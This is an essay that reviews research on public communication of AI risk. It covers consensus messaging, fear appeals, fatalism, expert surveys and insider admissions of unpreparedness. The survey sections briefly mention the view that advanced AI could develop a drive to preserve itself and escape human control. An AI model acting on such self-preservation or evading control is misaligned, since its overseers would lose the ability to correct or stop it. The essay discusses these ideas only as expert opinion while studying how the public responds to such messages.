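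The remaining third read the 97% figure and were also told that 88% of climate scientists agree climate change is a crisis, a number from a survey of people who write the UN climate panel's reports. Adding the second figure raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis by 0.23 standard deviations and made them more confident in those estimates. It did not increase their own belief that there is a crisis, their worry or their support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct, because participants had already guessed 84% on average, and that 88% leaves a visible minority who disagree.

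That null result may be the most useful one for AI. "We are not prepared", like "this is a crisis", is a judgement about how bad things are, while "humans cause climate change" is a claim about a cause. If most people already assume that experts are worried about AI, telling them so won't change much.

The study's samples were not representative. The team recruited largely through social media, and 68% of participants had a degree. Such people may already have been convinced, so a ceiling effect is possible.

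### Why the last step is hard to see

Other researchers are more hopeful about policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages indirectly increase support for climate action. *The gateway belief model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, also supports the model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers estimated different things. Većkalov and colleagues compared support in the message group with support in the control group, which gives the total effect. The model's supporters estimate the indirect effect, which they get by multiplying the links together. Suppose a message raises the estimate of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of estimate raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises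 support by 0.4. (Only the 0.47 is real.) The indirect effect on support is then:

0.47 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04

A direct comparison would need a very large sample to detect an effect that small. An indirect estimate needs far fewer participants because each link is strong enough to measure.

The multiplication has a weakness, because experimenters can randomise who sees the message but not who then comes to believe more or worry more. They have to infer the later links from correlations, and people who already favour action may be more willing to believe that scientists agree. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who think scientists agree about vaccination are much more likely to support it. But when the researchers gave people consensus messages and measured belief, worry and policy support in two waves, ten of the twelve effects were statistically indistinguishable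 from zero, including all four on policy support.

A message about how many AI experts think the companies are unprepared would probably change what people think experts believe, but its effect on support for safeguards would be small and could be zero.

### What agreement tells people about the experts

People who hear that 97% of scientists agree may infer that the scientists are good at finding the truth, or that they share a bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which conclusion people draw, using a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Each person imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and then 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated how likely the claim was to be true, how able the scientists were to detect the truth, and how likely the scientists were to take a position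 regardless of the evidence.

Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from an even split to 99% agreement would therefore add about 12 points of belief, 7 of perceived skill and 5 of perceived bias.

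Changes in how people saw the scientists, mainly their skill, accounted for 45% of the effect on belief. In two further samples, the shares were 40% and 9%, so the exact figure is unreliable.

For 26% of participants, however, belief on average fell as agreement rose. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54%. Random variation could explain most of that 54%, because participants were answering almost the same question twice on a sliding scale. Even if the extra two points made no difference to anyone, roughly half of the answers would fall by chance.

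An admission of unpreparedness would be harder for listeners to interpret. If 95% of AI safety researchers said that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, their agreement would suggest that they understand the problem, but they would be admitting that they can't solve it. Some listeners would also suspect that the researchers agree because they share an outlook or an interest in hype. Orchinik and colleagues found that a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by about 2 points, and belief in human-caused climate change by slightly more, on top of the effect of the agreement itself. A similar paragraph about AI might help by describing the control methods researchers have tried and where each one failed.

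### A favourable consensus about AI

In two preregistered experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested positive messages about scientific agreement on AI that benefits society. The messages indirectly raised support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. They led people to think that more scientists agreed, which made people more hopeful and their beliefs about AI more favourable.

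This is decent evidence that the first link in the gateway model holds for AI. It is weaker evidence for the later links, because people who support research may not support rules that constrain companies.

The experimenters also looked at collective scientific efficacy, or people's sense of how well scientists can work together. Where it was low, the messages worked more through beliefs, and where it was high, they worked more through hope. An admission of unpreparedness probably lowers this kind of efficacy, because it shows that scientists have not yet managed something together. If the pattern held for bad news, an admission would work more by changing what people believe about the danger than by changing how hopeful they feel.

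### Where AI researchers disagree

Climate communicators can cite the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. No comparable figure exists for AI experts, and existing surveys suggest that their agreement about catastrophe would be much lower.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk deserves attention and also think that people exaggerate it.

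Field found two clusters of answers. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, like other software, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as an agent that could develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers mostly took the second view. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

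The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and a third of the sample had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

These numbers are rough. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and the sample included around ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey also came out well before the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds. A much larger AI Impacts survey of machine learning authors, which Field summarises, points to a similar split, with roughly 40% of respondents putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99%, while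 Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks it is effectively zero.

Experts agree more about regulation than about the size of the danger. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, AI experts and the American public both worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much.

### What a little dissent does

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) report a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans read about scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume near-total agreement unless told otherwise.

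This is hard to reconcile with the gateway belief model, which assumes that people underestimate agreement. In the experiments that van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled, the typical estimate of agreement before any message was about 69%. One possible explanation is that people who hear nothing about a debate don't picture dissenting scientists, but give a cautious number when a survey asks for one. Telling them that 80% of scientists agree would then make them aware of the other 20%.

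In a meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues, telling people that experts disagree lowered attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations but did not detectably change the experts' credibility. Disagreement seems to hurt people's views of the cause more than their views of the experts.

Field's survey found substantial dissent among experts. On this evidence, leading with the share of experts who expect a catastrophe would be a poor way to build support for safeguards. Leaving out the debate is no longer realistic either, because the public has been watching AI researchers contradict each other since at least September 2026.

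### Agreeing on unpreparedness without agreeing on the odds

Experts who disagree about the odds of catastrophe might still agree that nobody is ready. An estimate of those odds combines at least three judgements: how likely somebody is to build superintelligence in the period, how likely it is that nobody will have learned to control it by then, and how likely an uncontrolled system is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one researcher puts these at 80%, 50% and 40%, and another puts them at 20%, 25% and 10% (all invented):

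0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5%

The estimates differ by a factor of 32, but both researchers could sign a statement that nobody can reliably control such a system today, because none of the six numbers is about today. Dalrymple and Hubinger are a similar real example, since their estimates differ but neither claims that the problem is under control.

Experts may not agree that we are unprepared. Garriga-Alonso thinks that current strategies will be enough. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Someone who holds either view may think there is little to prepare for. Field didn't ask whether today's methods could control a system more capable than its makers, and no published survey of AI researchers seems to include such a direct question.

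The July letter asking the government to help pace AI development comes closest to a collective admission of unpreparedness. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees had signed it, a lower count than the one on Willison's weblog, perhaps because people kept adding their names. The signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, did not have to give a probability of disaster. By asking for outside help with slowing down, the employees implied that their companies can't manage it alone.

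As a consensus message, the letter is incomplete because it gives the number of employees who signed but no total, so readers can't tell what share signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues did count similar texts, such as one citing a report by 300 expert scientists, as consensus messages, so research on these messages can include headcounts as well as percentages.

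The signatures weren't independent of one another either. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people who see that many others have endorsed something copy them instead of using their own judgement. That could easily happen with a public letter signed by famous people, or in a week when Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, all backed Coxon in public. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". An anonymous survey inside the companies, with a reported response rate, would be much better evidence of what employees think.

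A truthful message is possible in the meantime, but some tempting versions fail:

- **"77% of AI experts say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks."** The number is accurate, but the sentence hides the 43% who think such risks are overstated, and it rests on 111 people.
- **"Experts agree that AI companies are not prepared."** This may be true, but no survey supports it yet.
- **"AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of alignment science both say the alignment problem isn't solved."** Every part of this is true.

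The last version admits that experts disagree, which might reduce support if Aklin and Urpelainen's result applies. But support might not fall, because their disagreement is about the odds, while the message's case for acting rests on the lack of readiness. Researchers could test this by giving one group the sentence about disagreement, another the sentence about the unsolved problem, a third both and a fourth neither.

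### Backfire, strictly defined

A message backfires when the people who receive it end up further from the position it supports than similar people who didn't receive it, by more than chance would explain. People who worry about alarming messages often use the word for almost any disappointing result. The invented figures below show how backfire differs from two other disappointing results. In each case, 60% of the control group favour mandatory testing of AI models, both at the time of the message and a month later.

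| Result | Message group, straight afterwards | Message group, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire | 53% | 53% |
| No effect | 60% | 60% |
| An effect that fades | 67% | 61% |

A message can also persuade some people less than others. If it raises support by eight points among Democrats and two among Republicans, Republicans have resisted it more, but it hasn't backfired among them. To show backfire in a group, researchers need to find that support fell within that group.

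A 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea of a backfire effect famous. They showed students mock news articles, including one in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students also read a correction citing the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who didn't to believe that Iraq had the weapons.

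In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the same effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarised topics, where backfire should be most likely, but found no correction that reliably triggered it. On the whole, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side. A year later Briony Swire-Thompson and two colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. They blamed part of the confusion on unreliable measures and weak designs, since a noisy question put to a small subgroup will sometimes produce a reversal by chance. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfire is rare, and that false beliefs last because corrections wear off or because politicians and the media drown them out.

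These experiments corrected false beliefs about facts. An admission of unpreparedness corrects a vaguer impression that the people in charge know what they are doing, and listeners may not hold that impression strongly enough to defend it. This is another reason to doubt that an admission would backfire by strengthening the impression. Listeners could still become fatalistic, though, because fatalism can grow even among people who accept a warning.

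### Irritation at being told what experts think

Researchers have argued longer about reactance, the irritation people feel when a message seems to push them. In 2019, Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski reported that consensus messages about climate change caused reactance among people who doubted that climate change was happening, particularly Republicans, but not in their sample as a whole. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) describe the debate that followed in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*.

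In *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance*, van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz (2019) could not repeat the finding in any group of a large national sample, although conservatives found the messages more manipulative than liberals did. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart then used both sides' procedures in one study and found more reactance among people who saw a consensus message than among those who saw none. Republicans accounted for this difference. In *Do Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance?*, van der Linden, Cook and colleagues (2021) replied that the difference between the parties was too small to count as strong evidence.

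The dispute concerns a feeling, and Rode and colleagues asked what the feeling does to people's views. Ma and colleagues had reported that the message lowered policy support by way of reactance, but that is an indirect effect, with the same weakness as the indirect effects in the gateway model. They didn't report whether people who saw the message ended up less supportive overall. Rode and colleagues pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants and compared attitudes with and without a consensus message:

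| Group | Effect on climate attitudes (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

The estimate for conservatives is small and could be zero, but it isn't negative, so it doesn't show backfire. Other kinds of climate message had about the same effect on conservatives (0.08), so consensus messages aren't unusually ineffective with them. Većkalov and colleagues found that people on the right corrected their estimates of scientific agreement slightly more than others did, probably because their initial estimates were less accurate.

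Twenty experiments are too few to detect small differences between groups, as Rode and colleagues acknowledge. Averages can also hide people whose belief falls as expert agreement rises, as it did for a quarter of Orchinik and colleagues' participants. What participants inferred about the scientists predicted those drops better than party, age or education did. An experiment on AI could miss such people if it compared only Democrats with Republicans. Asking participants whether they think AI researchers are skilled, biased or both would be better.

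Admissions of unpreparedness should provoke less reactance than the demands that come with them. "We do not yet have a plan" does not call for any action, but a listener who dislikes a demand such as "Congress must pause AI" may also turn against the person who made the admission. Hubinger's reply contained no demand, which probably helped with people who dislike regulation but left supporters with nothing specific to ask for.

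Consensus messages are more likely to lose their effect over time than to backfire. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that still detected the effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement days and weeks later, but the effect on belief may not last as long. In the vaccination study, a consensus message slightly raised belief in the first wave, possibly by chance, and the effect was gone by the second wave.

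Repetition may not make up the loss. Većkalov and colleagues found that the 97% message had a smaller effect on people who already knew it, and they expect the effect to shrink further with each exposure. Anyone who followed the news in September 2026 has already heard that the companies have no plan for superintelligence, so another researcher repeating it would teach them little. A researcher who named a specific failing they hadn't heard of, as Ball did with incident reporting, might teach them more.

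## Fear, hope and fatalism

A reader can fully believe Hubinger's post and agree that the danger is badly managed, yet still not want new rules because she thinks they wouldn't help. Admissions could therefore reduce support for safeguards, even while making AI seem more dangerous, if they turn enough people into fatalists. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns that frighten people about smoking, HIV or cancer.

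### Fear with and without a remedy

The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, a person who receives a frightening message first judges whether the threat is serious and likely to affect her. If so, she judges whether the recommended step would work (response efficacy) and whether she could take it (self-efficacy), which together make up her efficacy belief.

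If her efficacy belief is high, she tries to reduce the danger, for instance by no longer texting while driving. If it is low, she tries to reduce the fear instead, perhaps by persuading herself that she can text and drive safely. In the model, the first response is called danger control and the second fear control, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains. Fear control can include reactance.

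The model needs some adjusting to fit AI. A health campaign asks people to do something themselves, but legislatures and companies would have to put AI safeguards in place. The public only has to answer a pollster, sign a petition or vote, which most people know they can do. Response efficacy, the belief that the safeguard would work, therefore matters more.

Fear control is also not quite the same as fatalism. The driver who decides he can text safely is denying the danger, while a fatalist accepts it and sees no way out. In a survey, the driver would report low risk and the fatalist high risk, but both might decline to support a rule. Measuring only support would therefore not distinguish them.

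### Harm, or merely less good

Researchers disagree about what happens when a message frightens people without offering a remedy. The strong hypothesis is that the message backfires, while the weak hypothesis is that it works, but less well than one that offers a remedy.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested both hypotheses by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement but still positive without one, which supports the weak hypothesis.

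Leaving out a remedy is different from denying that one exists, and an admission such as "nobody can control this" is closer to denial. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons that covered only intentions and behaviour. The table gives the effect of frightening messages compared with no message or a less frightening one, in standard deviations.

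| What the frightening message included | Effect | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the step works or that people can take it | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| No such statement | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| A statement that the step works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Doubt about whether it works | 0.23 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
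| A statement that the step is hard to take | 0.09 (may be chance) | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no worse than messages that left it out, and they didn't backfire. These are the closest tests so far of a message like "nobody can control this", but they don't match it very closely. Only 17 comparisons, with 1,311 participants, tested messages that cast doubt on the remedy, and some of those messages expressed only mild doubt. One warned that people could catch HIV even when using a condom, which still makes a condom seem much better than nothing.

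Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages without pilot evidence that the campaign raises efficacy. Their standard is stricter, but six studies can't settle much. They also found that threat had no effect when efficacy was low, which doesn't show that it does harm.

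Some individual studies seem to show frightening messages backfiring. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message moved people the wrong way by 0.60 standard deviations when it described asking for help as hard, and the right way by 1.40 when it described it as easy. But each comparison involved only 22 people, so the first result could easily be chance. In a larger study by Wong and Cappella, with more than 270 people in each comparison, the effects were −0.01 for low-efficacy messages and 0.81 for high-efficacy ones.

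Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison (*d* = −0.05, with a wide margin of error). An insider who has already mentioned human extinction probably gains nothing by describing it more vividly.

These averages come mostly from research on health. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, 80% of the comparisons concerned health, and the 11 that concerned the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06. Those topics are more like AI, because one person's action does little to remove the danger. A frightening message about AI probably has a smaller effect than these averages suggest, whether or not it offers a remedy.

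### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking because it is a shared danger that depends on what governments do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 types of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage.

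The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most of the 11 messages, raising the share who agreed by 12.1 percentage points. In a test of real effort, participants could search through sets of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a tree. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group.

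Vlasceanu and colleagues offer two main explanations for why some messages reduced tree planting. One is that these messages also took the longest, and participants may have had limited time for the survey. The other is learned helplessness, the sense that planting a few trees is futile against so large a problem. The time explanation seems more likely to me, because writing a letter to a child about one's own climate efforts also reduced tree planting, and that isn't a gloomy exercise. However, some of the reductions remained after the team adjusted for time, so time can't fully explain them.

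Policy support is the outcome that matters most for AI safeguards. The gloomy message didn't lower it on average, but it did among people whose belief in climate change was about 65 or lower on a 100-point scale. This is better evidence of backfire than in most studies, although the team hadn't measured people's beliefs beforehand and had to estimate them with a statistical model. Average belief was about 86, so most participants were outside the group that reacted badly. The public's views on AI are less settled, so a larger share of listeners could be in a similar position.

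Messages suggesting that collective action works did better. They raised policy support among people with modest to high belief, though they too had little effect on sceptics.

Other experiments have varied only how a message ends. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had people read articles about global warming that began with the same facts but ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. After the catastrophic ending, readers who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming. The psychologists argued that the bleak version threatened this belief and readers protected it by doubting the facts, a response much like fear control. But in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues found that pessimistic endings made people see more risk and strengthened their belief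 that their own actions matter.

The results may differ because an ending can be pessimistic without being fatalistic. "We are failing, and time is short" is pessimistic, but it implies that doing better would help. "We do not yet have a plan" is closer to that message than to "it is too late".

The sharing result is also relevant to September 2026, when Coxon's post spread very fast. The climate tournament suggests that gloomy messages can spread quickly without necessarily changing what people support or do. Research on vaccination shows a similar pattern. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports stronger effects on attitudes and information-seeking than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of those studies measured behaviour, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus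 vaccination.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment from her Oxford master's dissertation that directly compared fear and hope in messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

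The fearful article raised people's perception of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. The fearful article cut the share who rated the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who rated it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It would have had a larger effect if people had found it as believable as the other two articles.

Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences among the three could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who felt more fear were more supportive, whichever article they read. The hopeful article frightened people less, but it made up for this by being more credible and by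 making them think regulation would be more effective.

The pattern was different for a six-month pause on some AI development. The fearful article had the largest effect, and fear was associated with more support and hope with less. That makes sense, since someone who has read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause.

An expert who admits unpreparedness tells people that efforts to reduce the risk are not on track, which is roughly the opposite of the hopeful article's message. If Roniger's results carried over, such an admission should raise support for a pause more than hopeful messages do, and support for a regulator about as much. But no group in her study read an admission like this. Her fearful article didn't mention remedies, whereas an insider who says that nobody knows how to control AI casts doubt on a remedy.

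Roniger acknowledges that she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing among statistical methods. She also wrote the articles herself and, in a reply to a reader, agreed that they must differ in more than emotion. With only one article for each tone, it's unclear whether the tone or something else in the text caused the difference. Her reply also mentions that Republicans in the sample saw more risk from AI but supported regulation less.

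### The case against extinction messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues use a message test and a psychological explanation to argue against talk of catastrophe. The test is the stronger support.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs scored highest, with children also near the top, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk came last in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

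This method, maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't rate everything highly. It can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works, because there is no control group and some message always comes last. Suppose the six themes would raise petition-signing by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 percentage points. The ranking would be the same if the effects were 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, but the extinction message, which ranked last, would then reduce signing. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they often do badly.

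The explanation has three parts. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so miss how quickly AI could improve, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues say they are inferring that these psychological theories apply to AI and have no direct experimental evidence that they do.

Fear-appeal research gives the first part only weak support. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which makes predictions about how people respond to messages that mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues could confirm none of the predictions they tested. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. The margins of error overlap slightly. Mentioning death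 may weaken a message, but messages that mentioned it still worked on average.

The third part is more plausible, and it suggests that narrower admissions could be useful. A missing plan for superintelligence is remote from most people's lives. But people already know that airlines and hospitals report accidents, so they can easily grasp Ball's admission about incident reporting at OpenAI. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that laws passed in response to familiar harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, could require testing, audits and whistleblower protection that would later help against larger dangers. They caution that lawmakers might instead stop at age limits.

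### Danger multiplied by effectiveness

Simple arithmetic shows when fatalism would outweigh alarm. Suppose a person values a safeguard according to how much danger she thinks it would remove:

value of acting = perceived danger × share of the danger the safeguard would remove

Before hearing an admission, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI disaster and that mandatory testing would remove half of it. Testing is then worth 10 percentage points of danger to her (0.20 × 0.50). An insider's admission raises her estimate of the danger to 40%. (All the numbers here are invented.) If she still thinks testing would remove half of it, the value doubles to 20 points. If the admission also makes her doubt testing, the value falls below the original 10 points only when she thinks testing would remove less than 25% of the danger:

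0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The admission can therefore halve her confidence in the safeguard without reducing her support for it. But this depends on how much the admission raises her estimate of the danger, which depends on what that estimate was before.

| Perceived danger, before and after the admission | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness below which support falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
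| 20%, then 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 60%, then 70% | 50% | 43% |
| 80%, then 85% | 50% | 47% |

A discouraging message is most likely to reduce support for safeguards among people who are already alarmed. It can hardly raise their estimate of the danger, so a small loss of confidence in safeguards is enough to lower their support.

Vlasceanu and colleagues found the reverse. Gloom lowered policy support among people who were less convinced about climate change. The formula assumes that listeners accept the warning and then reason calmly about it. Less convinced people may instead have rejected the warning, as Feinberg and Willer's readers did, or resented the attempt to frighten them. A researcher would need to measure both perceived danger and perceived effectiveness to find out which had happened.

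The calculation also has to be separate for each safeguard. The same admission could lower a listener's confidence in testing to 20%, making testing worth 8 points, and lead her to think that a pause would remove 60% of the danger, making a pause worth 24. Her support would then fall for testing and rise for a pause, and a poll only about "AI regulation" could miss both changes.

### Three ways of putting it

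An insider can say roughly the same thing in ways that leave more or less hope for a remedy:

- **"We have no plan"** concerns one company's own efforts. A listener may think that government or other researchers could do better, or may lose faith in testing. Hubinger's "yet" makes the first response a little more likely.
- **"Nobody can control this"** rules out everyone, including regulators, so it does most to undermine testing. A pause doesn't need that control, so it survives better, although some listeners will take the sentence to mean that nobody can stop AI companies either.
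- **"We need rules to slow us down"** names a remedy and implies that it would work on the speaker's own company. It is less alarming, and people who suspect the companies' motives may discount it.

The table illustrates these guesses with invented numbers for a listener who initially puts the danger at 20% and thinks testing would remove 50% of it and a pause would remove 60%.

| Wording | Perceived danger | Testing would remove | Value of testing (points) | A pause would remove | Value of a pause (points) |
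|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 20% | 50% | 10 | 60% | 12 |
| "We have no plan" | 40% | 35% | 14 | 60% | 24 |
| "Nobody can control this" | 45% | 15% | 7 | 50% | 23 |
| "We need rules to slow us down" | 30% | 60% | 18 | 70% | 21 |

With these numbers, only "nobody can control this" reduces the value of testing, while all three wordings make a pause more attractive. Different numbers would change the ranking, but the wording should still matter more for testing than for a pause.

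An insider could also combine an admission with a remedy, as Pachocki did with his call for mandatory safety bars. Fear appeals that offered a remedy had, on average, about twice the effect of those that didn't, which supports this approach. But Roniger's mixed article, which moved from fear to hope much as such a statement would, raised support for a regulator no more clearly than the other two. Her hopeful material also described progress in reducing the risks, whereas governments still have to carry out Pachocki's remedy.

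### Giving up on what?

People can feel fatalistic about the technology, the companies or the government, and each kind of fatalism affects support for safeguards differently. Someone who thinks nobody can control advanced AI has a reason to doubt almost every rule short of stopping development. Pessimism about companies can increase support, because people who think companies will never restrain themselves have a reason to want outside rules. Doubt that government will act may hardly affect poll answers, because respondents asked whether they favour mandatory testing can imagine that the law has already passed. It probably does affect whether they write to their representatives.

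All three can be part of a single estimate of effectiveness. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that government will pass and enforce a testing law, a 90% chance that companies will comply, and that testing would then remove 70% of the danger:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50

If an admission lowers the last figure to 30%, her overall estimate falls to about 22%, just below the 25% at which support fell in the earlier example. If her trust in government halves instead, her overall estimate falls to 25%, which is only just enough to offset the increased danger.

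Researchers have measured some of these beliefs about AI better than others. Roniger's question about how effective regulation would be comes closest to measuring the overall estimate, but it can't show which part of the estimate changed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they do. That measures distrust, but someone can distrust a company and still be confident that a law would restrain it. Polls of trust in government have the same limitation.

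Fatalism about the technology itself has been studied least. Respondents to the five-country survey saw technological change and AI as things that happen to them. This suggests that they feel powerless, but not necessarily that they believe nobody could change the outcome. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an insider's admission changes whether people think anyone could control or stop advanced AI.

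## From worry and distrust to demand for regulation

An insider's admission may leave listeners who haven't turned fatalistic more worried about AI and less trusting of the companies that build it, which would likely make them want stricter rules. But it may also lower their trust in the government that would have to write and enforce those rules. Research has found that distrust of companies increases support for regulation, while distrust of government reduces it.

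### Why distrust might raise the demand for rules, or lower it

The argument that distrust of companies makes people want rules has four steps:

1. Companies can profit from activities that harm other people.
2. Someone who distrusts companies expects them to do this unless they are stopped.
3. Rules prevent some of the harm, even if the officials enforcing them are incompetent or corrupt.
4. She therefore wants rules.

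*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) turns this reasoning into a model to explain why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. In the model, a person who opens a business earns between 0 and 1. "Uncivic" owners also do more than 1 unit of harm to everyone else, for example by polluting, while civic owners do none. If society votes to regulate, honest officials reject every application to open a business. Corrupt officials approve anyone who pays a bribe, and their most profitable bribe is 0.5.

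Suppose that everyone is uncivic, including the officials, and that each business does, say, 2 units of harm. Without rules, everybody opens a business and earns 0.5 on average, so society loses 1.5 per person. With rules, only the half whose business would earn more than 0.5 will pay the bribe. They earn 0.75 on average, which is 0.375 per person across the population, and do 1 unit of harm per person. The bribes only move money around, so society loses 0.625 per person. Even with corrupt officials, the rules cut the loss by more than half. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." With the same harm of 2, society does better without rules only if fewer than about 27% of people are uncivic.

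The evidence came from up to 57 countries. Differences in distrust between countries accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps were needed to open a business legally. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to think competition harmful and to want government to take more responsibility. But the pattern across countries didn't hold among the poorer ones alone. The main measure of distrust was also whether people thought "you need to be very careful" with others, which is very different from their opinion of a company like OpenAI.

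The opposing argument starts from the government:

1. A rule helps only if government writes it sensibly and enforces it.
2. Someone who distrusts government expects it to fail at this.
3. She therefore expects little benefit from the rule, and may fear that officials will abuse it.
4. She is less inclined to support it.

Research on environmental policy fits this argument, since it finds that people who trust their government more tend to be more willing to accept green taxes and bans on some kinds of energy.

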